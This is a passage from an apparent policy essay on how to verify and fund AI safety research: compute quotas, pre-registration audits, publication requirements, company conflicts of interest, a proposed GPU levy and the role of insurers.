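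One way to check that chips are used for safety research is to have researchers write down their question, and how they will measure success, before they get the chips. The inspector could then pick projects at random and compare the results with the plan. This catches capabilities work crudely relabelled as safety, but not a project that serves both purposes. Looking at how the company later uses the research is of limited help. Reinforcement learning from human feedback went into nearly every chatbot, and an inspector who reclassified it for that reason would be punishing safety researchers for inventing something useful.

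The AI Futures Project's plan calls for "transparent" research, which may do more than any inspector to stop companies from passing off capability projects as safety work. If a company can count research towards its minimum only by publishing it, mislabelling a valuable capability project means giving it to competitors, which most companies would rather not do. But publication would also share real safety work that improves capabilities with every developer, and some results, such as ways to get round a monitor, should go to the regulator in confidence.

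A rule that companies can partly evade may still be worth having. Suppose a law requires companies to devote 20% of their computing power to safety, and one that used to devote 5% meets the target with 12% real safety research and 8% relabelled capability work. Even though the inspector missed the relabelling, the share going to safety research has more than doubled.

### Who pays and who picks the questions

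If a company runs the research that a law makes it pay for, it also decides what to study. The tobacco companies showed how badly this can go. Mills writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and will be under pressure to keep releasing better models to justify those valuations. That pressure gives them much more reason to study how to make the next model safe enough to sell than whether to train it at all.

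AI company researchers do publish awkward findings, such as OpenAI's report on Astra. I worry less about false results than about studies that nobody starts or releases, which outsiders can't count.

Independent groups have a milder version of the same difficulty. Mills reports a lack of trust in them because some evaluators have close ties to the industry and AI research draws on a shared pool of investors and funders. Curi says Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money for Britain's Alignment Project. A company grant is less of a problem when someone else chooses the projects and the researchers can publish without permission, but a group that needs the company's models for its next study may still hesitate to offend it.

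Under a tax, AI companies would pay for safety research, but a public body would choose which projects to fund. The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research, according to Gan. A 1% levy on what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026 would raise about $7 billion, four times what philanthropists expected to give to AI safety. The tax collector would only have to count purchases, without knowing what the companies used the chips for. The public body would still have to tell good safety proposals from bad ones, but it could refuse a doubtful one, which is much easier than proving that a company has mislabelled its own work. It would also need researchers to fund and chips for them to use, so it might be better for companies to pay part of the levy in computing time.

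Insurers could also fund this research, as they funded car crash tests, but few of them lose money on AI accidents yet. The liability rules in the SAFE AI Act could change that if developers insured themselves against harm from their models and insurers wanted to understand the risk.
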